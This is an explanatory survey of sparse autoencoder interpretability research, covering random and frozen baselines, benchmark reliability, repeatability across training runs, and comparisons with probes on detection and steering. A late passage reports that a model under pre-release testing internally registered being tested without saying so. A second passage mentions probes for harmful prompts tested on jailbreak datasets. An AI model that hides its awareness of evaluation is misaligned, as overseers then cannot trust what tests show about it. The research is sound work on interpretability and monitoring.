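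Editing a latent can show that ESM-2 or GraphCast uses a direction to make predictions, but it can't replace a laboratory experiment, because the model may have learned something false. Researchers can't strengthen a real hurricane, so they have to check latents for the atmosphere against new observations. For instance, the sea-ice latents should depart from their usual seasonal cycle in years when the ice does.

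## Checking the latents against random baselines and repeated runs

A readable latent may reflect patterns in the data, or chance matches in a large dictionary, rather than something the network learned. To test for this, researchers randomise the network's weights, or freeze part of the SAE at random values, and measure how much the scores fall. They also retrain the SAE from a different random start, or at a different size, and check whether the same latents appear.

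### Transformers with random weights

When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, automated interpretability scores could tell the shuffled model from the real one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried a similar test on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of several versions of each model:

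- the trained model
- two copies with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix (one copy kept the trained token embeddings)
- the model as it was before training
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word looked different each time.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the marked tokens activate that latent.

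In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained one, while the control was close to chance. The gap was widest for the smallest models, which fits the earlier result on one layer. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss recovered is inconclusive because a random model predicts badly with or without the SAE.

The random and trained models had different kinds of latents. In a random copy of the largest model, one latent fired on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. In the random models, latents at every depth mostly fired on one token or a few. In the trained models, the spread grew with depth, and some latents fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. An average interpretability score doesn't reveal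 these latents, because "fires on the word *small*" is at least as easy to verify as an abstract description.

It isn't surprising that a random network preserves information about tokens. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries. Multiplying by any matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse code z is the same, so an SAE could still find it. Random networks may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed vectors through a random two-layer network, the outputs were about as easy to encode sparsely whether the inputs had sparse structure or were Gaussian noise. GloVe word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues don't determine whether preserving or adding structure matters more in transformers.

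The scoring method probably contributes as well. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, considered the results valid but thought the automated scoring partly explained them.

The paper's first version had a stronger title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the current version, Heap and colleagues make the narrower claim that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE found learned computations. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and their token measure suggests that SAEs do learn more from trained models. Outside labels can also distinguish trained models from random ones. Simon and Zou's SAEs matched 143 protein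 concepts in ESM-2 and none in its shuffled copy.

### Synthetic vectors with known features

Randomising the network tests whether a latent depends on learning, but not whether the SAE found the right features, since nobody has a list of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses synthetic vectors built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per vector. To favour the SAEs, the paper matches their settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

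| | All features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 67% | 71% |
| Features recovered by these three | almost none | 7–9% |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

In the first setting, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but explained 67% of the variance, which would look respectable on a real model. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its inputs fairly well with the wrong directions. In the second setting, how often a feature appeared ranged from about one in 16 inputs to one in 300,000, and almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common.

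Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because fixing the number of latents per input leaves less room for alternative codes. They regard their test as easier than a real network because the features are independent, but it is harder in one respect, since its active features interfere with each other more. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other 19 shift a latent's dot product with the input by about √(19/100) ≈ 0.44, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for 160 active directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. The failure rates therefore can't be carried over to real models.

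TopK was also the best of the four on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated. With k = 20, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. TopK also had the higher explained variance (90%, compared with 80% for BatchTopK), so reconstruction can sometimes indicate which SAE recovers the true features better.

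### Freezing part of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, so what each latent responds to is fixed apart from its threshold. The decoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

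The paper reports that these baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing score is the accuracy of the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a text's language, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing other facts about Paris.

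These numbers come from different baselines. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder, and the editing score to the soft-frozen one. The results are easier to judge separately. These are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
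| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder is much less restricted than its name suggests. Let u be a latent's random starting direction and v any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to:

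d = 0.8u + 0.6v

This has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with u, so it is allowed, and its cosine similarity with v is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a given random start, so each latent can turn a good part of the way towards almost any feature. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature can already carry a lot of information about it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this is the chance of pointing *exactly* at the feature.

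They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but one-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The two downstream scores therefore don't depend much on where the decoder points. This may be partly because the encoder remains free to learn. Probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes.

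For the frozen decoder results in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew random directions with the same covariance as real activations, so this baseline isn't purely random either. This worked better than drawing directions evenly from the whole space, which gave an explained variance of 0.430 and a one-latent probing score of 0.669.

The trained SAE clearly beats the frozen encoder, which is the strictest control for probing and interpretability. In probing, the trained SAE scored 0.221 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the frozen encoder scored 0.138 above it, or about 62% as much. Most of the frozen encoder's margin may come from selection, since some of its 73,728 random latents will correlate with almost any concept. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, so their mean can't be higher than 0.79, while the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88.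 Still, 30% is a lot for latents with random encoder directions, and it is reason enough not to trust a handful of well-described latents.

The editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing would fail the first test and pass the second, so the baseline is about 0.5. In layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, nearly all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. One frozen JumpReLU SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about whether training helped at those two sites. In layer 12, where the trained SAE did well, freezing the decoder removed most of its advantage over an edit that does nothing.

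The word "match" also needs qualifying, because the paper's significance tests found trained SAEs significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the tests might have missed real differences in the other comparisons.

An SAE can do fairly well on standard tests with half of its directions fixed at random, so a good score is weak evidence unless it is reported alongside the score of a frozen version. Korznikov and colleagues recommend this comparison, and describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They found similar results in a brief look at CLIP. Some latents of a trained SAE were clearly more coherent than those of an SAE with random weights, but in two of the four layers many were ambiguous.

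### How repeatable the tests are

Small gaps between a trained SAE and a baseline matter only if the test can detect them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for language-model SAEs. The first check was simply to run each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The SAE came from *Gemma Scope* and covers the same layer as the table above. The last column is how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real:

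| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, five latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The headline gap in probing, 0.72 against 0.69, is too small for a single run to detect. Averaging three runs helps, but the difference still wasn't significant in Korznikov and colleagues' own test, so the test can't rank the two SAEs or show that they are equal. Five-latent probing is more repeatable, and there the trained SAE leads the frozen-decoder SAE by 0.052, more than four times the smallest reliable difference. The interpretability gap of about 0.03 is also larger than the noise.

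A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and compared their test scores with how well their directions matched the true ones. Scores from probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true match when the concept was a feature the SAE could be expected to learn, but only 0.01 when the feature was too rare for that. Probing with 16 latents barely distinguished the SAEs. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

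Two other tests, which remove latents and check whether a classifier changes as intended, failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation should make the classifier for one category worse while leaving the others unchanged. At the usual setting of 10 latents, its score had no correlation with the true match. Spurious correlation removal aims to remove a bias that the classifier picked up from its training examples. On this test, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs on Gemma 2 2B trained for longer, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

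Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. On one-latent probing, a different SAE came first each time. When similar designs are trained only once each, the best score may therefore be due to chance. The interpretability score could not be checked against known features, because synthetic vectors have no text to describe.

### Training again from another random start

If an SAE finds the features a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same vectors should find them too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this with TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. The paper pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction, and counts a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner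 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared between runs. On an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,072 latents were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents seemed interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and fired on letters inside longer words, so the second SAE apparently did not learn the first latent. On average, though, latents that appeared in more SAEs also had better descriptions.

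Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the vectors, one of several, rather than a complete list of the network's features. They also point out that the team behind the public *Gemma Scope* collection used the same random seed for every SAE, so some of the similarity between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come from their shared starting weights.

A later study used many more runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. Their rule is more lenient, since any latent with a similar decoder direction counts as a match. Most latents fell near one of two extremes. The table calls a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

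| Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

ReLU autoencoders are the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but they reconstruct worse. As the training set grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of TopK latents that were unstable fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

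The unstable latents matter less to the model. They fire less often, and their descriptions are mostly about pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged both reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable latents change individually from run to run, but together they fill much the same part of the space each time, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably. The other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because many sets of directions cover a plane about equally well and each run settles on a different one. The circular features that Fel and colleagues studied in vision models could cause the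 same problem. Where this happens, claims about individual latents aren't reproducible, even though the group is.

Unlike interpretability scores, stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though many latents still had good descriptions. Repeated training is therefore one of the better ways to detect structure that depends on learning, but it doesn't prove that a latent is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 moves towards mixed features even when it starts from the right ones, so repeated runs could produce the same wrong features. In the table, lowering k makes latents more stable, but it may also make them less accurate.

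### Larger and smaller dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) found that latents also vary with dictionary size, as Gerasimov and colleagues summarise it, and argued that they aren't the basic units of a network. Paulo and Belrose report that the same work used a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", to break latents down into more specific parts. Together with feature splitting, this suggests that a larger dictionary may just divide the space into finer pieces, and that there may be no correct size.

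Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the disagreement is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that every vector is an exact sum of a few "atoms" from a long list:

vector = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M, with at most K of the z's above zero

The atoms' directions must also be distinct enough that a vector determines which atoms are in it. If all combinations of K atoms occur with enough variety, the list is unique in the strong sense that any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly with fewer directions must use at least twice as many of them for some vectors.

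A real SAE has far fewer latents than there are atoms, so it can't learn them all. According to what the paper calls the recovery principle, it learns the most common atoms first. A larger SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. The paper compares this to choosing a small vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a pavement could invent one word for the pair, but would then struggle to mention a tree on its own. Separate words are more useful, and they stay useful as the vocabulary grows.

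The guarantee covers atom i in a dictionary of m latents if:

pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all atoms rarer than the m most common)

Here pᵢ is how often the atom is present and C is a constant. Suppose frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, so the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the first. The total frequency beyond rank m is about 1/m of the first atom's, and the condition holds for ranks up to √(m/C). Even if C were as small as 1, the guarantee would cover only 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. SAEs recovered far more atoms than this in the paper's simulations.

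The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The SAE must use the right L0 and get close to the lowest possible error. Any two atoms must sometimes occur apart, although a second theorem allows a general atom, such as "pet", to be present whenever a specific one, such as "dog", is. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic results fit the main idea, since the SAEs recovered common features and missed rare ones. But when all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered almost none, even with the right size and L0. This is consistent with the theorem because the SAE's error was far from the lowest possible, but it shows that ordinary training can fail to meet the theorem's conditions even in a simple case.

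### Testing the theory on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two text embedding models, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by when they fire gave 60% and 66%. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

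SAEs trained on different texts should also share latents for whatever the texts have in common. Pairs of SAEs trained on different sets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, including one pair in which only one training set came from Wikipedia-based data. At most 15% of principal components were shared, and typically 1%. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they must be perpendicular and each one depends on all those before it.

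The third concerns feature splitting. If a general latent disappears as the dictionary grows, it should return in a still larger one. The latent for words beginning with "a" did this in the Gemini dictionaries. The table shows how often it fired on words with three particular beginnings:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
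| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent, and each contained part of the "a" direction. The largest dictionary had room for both the general latent and the specific ones. But Peng and colleagues had also used a higher k for larger dictionaries, and the dip vanished when they used the same k for the smaller ones. Feature splitting in these models may therefore come mostly from too low an L0, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice to check for this.

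The theory also plausibly explains some of the seed results. When there are too few latents to cover every atom, two SAEs could agree on the common atoms and differ on the rare ones. In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, the latents that fired most often were shared by all the SAEs and the rarest were unique to one. But between these extremes, many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones, so rarity can't explain all of the disagreement. Features that share a plane, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic test, are another likely cause, and they violate the assumption that the atoms' directions are distinct enough to tell apart.

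Peng and colleagues leave residual streams for future work, so their results don't directly contradict the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured inside language models. They also don't test whether the atoms reflect the embedding model or the texts. A topic that is common in the training texts could produce a persistent latent in any embedding that groups similar passages. They compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by when their latents fire, and about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents matched, on topics such as mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. Two different networks could share such latents because they learned the same concepts, or because both preserve the same patterns in the text. Repeating the size test on an embedding model with random weights would help separate these explanations.

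## Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks

Outperforming an SAE with frozen random parts is an easy test for a trained SAE, because many practical tasks don't require an SAE. A harder test is to compare an SAE with a simple method on the same task. This comparison requires a way to score the results, but not a list of the network's true features.

Researchers have mostly compared the methods on detection and steering. Detection means deciding whether a concept is present in an input. The standard simple method is a linear probe, a classifier trained on the network's raw vectors using labelled examples. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its vectors as it runs:

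x′ = x + αd

Here α is the strength, and the direction d can be a latent's decoder direction or come from labelled examples.

In detection, an SAE's latents can't contain information that the raw vector lacks, because the SAE computes them from that vector. With unlimited labelled examples, the best possible classifier on the raw vectors would therefore be at least as good as the best one on the latents. But an SAE could help when labels are scarce or unreliable. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has to learn 3,584 weights, perhaps from 20 examples, while a probe on one well-chosen latent has to learn only one weight.

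### Probing under difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players' names and happy tweets. They mainly used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were a linear probe (logistic regression) and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw vectors.

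To imitate someone choosing a method in practice, the researchers picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Reporting the best of many SAE probes on the test data would have inflated the SAEs' results. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

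They then made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift (8 datasets) | Test texts translated or otherwise altered | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

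A latent for the phrase "living room" failed under distribution shift. On English text, it had an AUC (the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one) of 0.99. When the text was translated into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent never fired on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, using one dataset and each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used highest activations, SAE probes beat the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% with only the last token. But the baseline still used only the last token. When it also used the whole text, through learned attention weights, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call the results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

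Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a more practically important task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's refusals), then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new datasets. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than linear probes on the new prompts.

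The SAEs' training data had included little chat text, so the team trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap. Linear probes trained on SAE *reconstructions* also did worse on the new prompts. This suggests the reconstructions lacked some of the relevant information, so choosing better latents wouldn't have been enough.

### Detecting and steering with 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from automated descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote 144 labelled training examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

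The steering test used each method to try to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so an answer that ignores the concept scores zero even if it is fluent.

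These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
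| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means, a very simple method, subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from the average vector of the positive examples and uses the result as the direction. It beat the SAE on both tasks.

The SAE's low detection score mostly reflects bad descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, and they acknowledge that the automated descriptions are partly responsible for the lower score. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the vocabulary of the synthetic texts often revealed the concept, and the test provides little evidence of how well the better methods recognise meaning.

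A direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. Choosing a latent that detected the concept better didn't improve steering, and the linear probe had one of the best detection scores but scored below the SAE on steering.

### Choosing latents by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute much of the SAE's poor result to this mismatch. To compute a latent's output score, they use the unembedding matrix to find which tokens its decoder direction should promote. They then strengthen the latent while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the top-ranked of those tokens becomes.

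One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary" but had an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it too far made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in a later layer had an output score of 0.81, and at a moderate strength it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High output scores occurred mostly in the last third of the layers.

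On the *AxBench* concepts, keeping only latents with high output scores raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

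Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but not all of it comes from selection. At layer 31, about three quarters of the increase appeared when they reran the experiment with every latent, without filtering, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or the model's ratings are unstable. The filter also drops concepts whose latents have low output scores, while the averages for the other methods include all concepts. The filtered score therefore shows how well SAEs steer when they have a suitable latent, not how well they would steer toward any concept a user might request.

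Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated descriptions with labels from people. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag, then kept the 50 best pairs per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on *AxBench*, but below prompting. They also required a minimum output score, but removing this requirement made little difference.

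This is good evidence that the original labels limited the SAEs' performance. It doesn't show that an SAE can match LoRA on the same concepts, because the 50 best pairs by design cover topics that the SAE represents well. The tags were probably easier to work with, since prompting also scored higher with them than with the old descriptions.

A single best latent may also not be enough for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores did not give the best possible steering. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe worked about as well as the top-scoring ones. The paper connects this to feature splitting.

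### What the laboratories decided

In 2025, after its harmful-intent experiments, the Google DeepMind team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith and colleagues say their own results alone wouldn't have justified the change, and they also cite the negative results on probing and steering and another on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

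They expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and recommended that SAE research focus more on understanding the method's failures than on improving reconstruction. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues on the same team, described a broader move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. The team still released *Gemma Scope 2* for other researchers to use.

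Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components, the purpose for which it had developed SAEs. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey mostly cites urgency, because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation and do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change is therefore weak evidence about how well SAEs work.

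### Finding concepts that nobody specified

In all these comparisons, someone named the concept first. Peng and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is what the researcher wants to find. Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text, such as what makes people click on a headline:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
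3. Have a language model describe each selected latent.
4. Label headlines directly for the described concept, and check whether it really predicts clicks.

This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar analysis of the human preference data used to train chat models found that raters often favoured toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

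The same approach can reveal unexpected steps in a model's reasoning. Using a close relative of the SAE, Anthropic researchers studied a model writing a couplet. After the first line, which ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active. The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and interventions confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" could also have found this, but someone would have had to think of training one.

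*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAEs to analyze large collections of text, including the responses of chat models. Using an SAE revealed bigger differences between collections than having a language model read the texts, at a half to an eighth of the cost, and identified biases more reliably. It showed, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. Users can also choose which latents to include, for instance to group documents by tone and ignore topic.

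In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Like an SAE, this method doesn't require choosing a concept in advance, but it produces readable text instead of a list of latents. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. For discovery, it is a stronger competitor to SAEs than topic modelling or word counts.

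### Latents as a search vocabulary

A search engine offers a different kind of test, because it needs a vocabulary for matching queries to documents but doesn't need anyone to name the terms. *Latent Terms* gets this vocabulary from dense retrievers, which are models that find documents by comparing vectors. Its authors trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents on a retriever's token vectors, using ordinary web text, with 16 latents active per token. They added up each latent's activations over a document and took the square root of the total. They then scored documents with BM25, a classic formula for keyword search:

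score = Σⱼ qⱼ × idfⱼ × fⱼ(k₁ + 1) / (fⱼ + k₁K)

Here qⱼ and fⱼ are the strengths of latent j in the query and the document. The weight idfⱼ is higher for latents that occur in fewer documents, K grows with the document's length, and k₁ controls how quickly the latent's contribution levels off as fⱼ rises. With k₁ = 1.2 and K = 1, raising fⱼ from 1 to 4 increases that contribution by only 69%.

BM25 depends on some terms being common and others rare, as words are, and the latents had roughly this pattern. About a third responded to particular words, while most of the others covered broad topics such as archaeology. The table shows average ranking quality over 15 standard search datasets, where 1 is perfect:

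| Retriever | Its usual scoring | SAE latents with BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Ordinary BM25 on words scored 0.419. Latents from BERT, which was not trained for search, scored only 0.245, so the useful structure seems to come from the retriever's training.

The gains for Contriever and Nomic are compatible with the point that latents can't contain more information than the vectors, because these two retrievers normally compress each document into a single vector, while the SAE uses the vectors of all its tokens. The SAE did worse than GTE-ModernColBERT, which already compares token vectors. On LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weakness of single vectors, the latents raised the share of relevant documents found in Contriever's top 20 from 3% to 51%, while keyword search found 95%. Much of the benefit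 may therefore come from keeping the token vectors rather than from the SAE itself. Even so, the SAE makes them searchable with standard keyword software, without any search-specific training of its own.

### Why both sets of results can be right

A linear probe learns its direction from labels for one concept, so with enough labels it should usually outperform a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on that concept. The SAE learns its directions without those labels, and may have split the concept, merged it with another or missed it. However, an SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts when there is no named concept to train a probe on.

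Errors also matter less in discovery. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 headlines are about protests and have a click rate of 3%, while the rest have a rate of 2%. A latent fires on 600 of the protest headlines and nothing else. It is a poor detector because it misses 40% of the protest headlines. But the headlines that activate it have a click rate of 3%, compared with 2.04% for the others, so a researcher can still use it to find the link between protests and clicks. The researcher can then label every headline as about protests or not, and stop using the latent.

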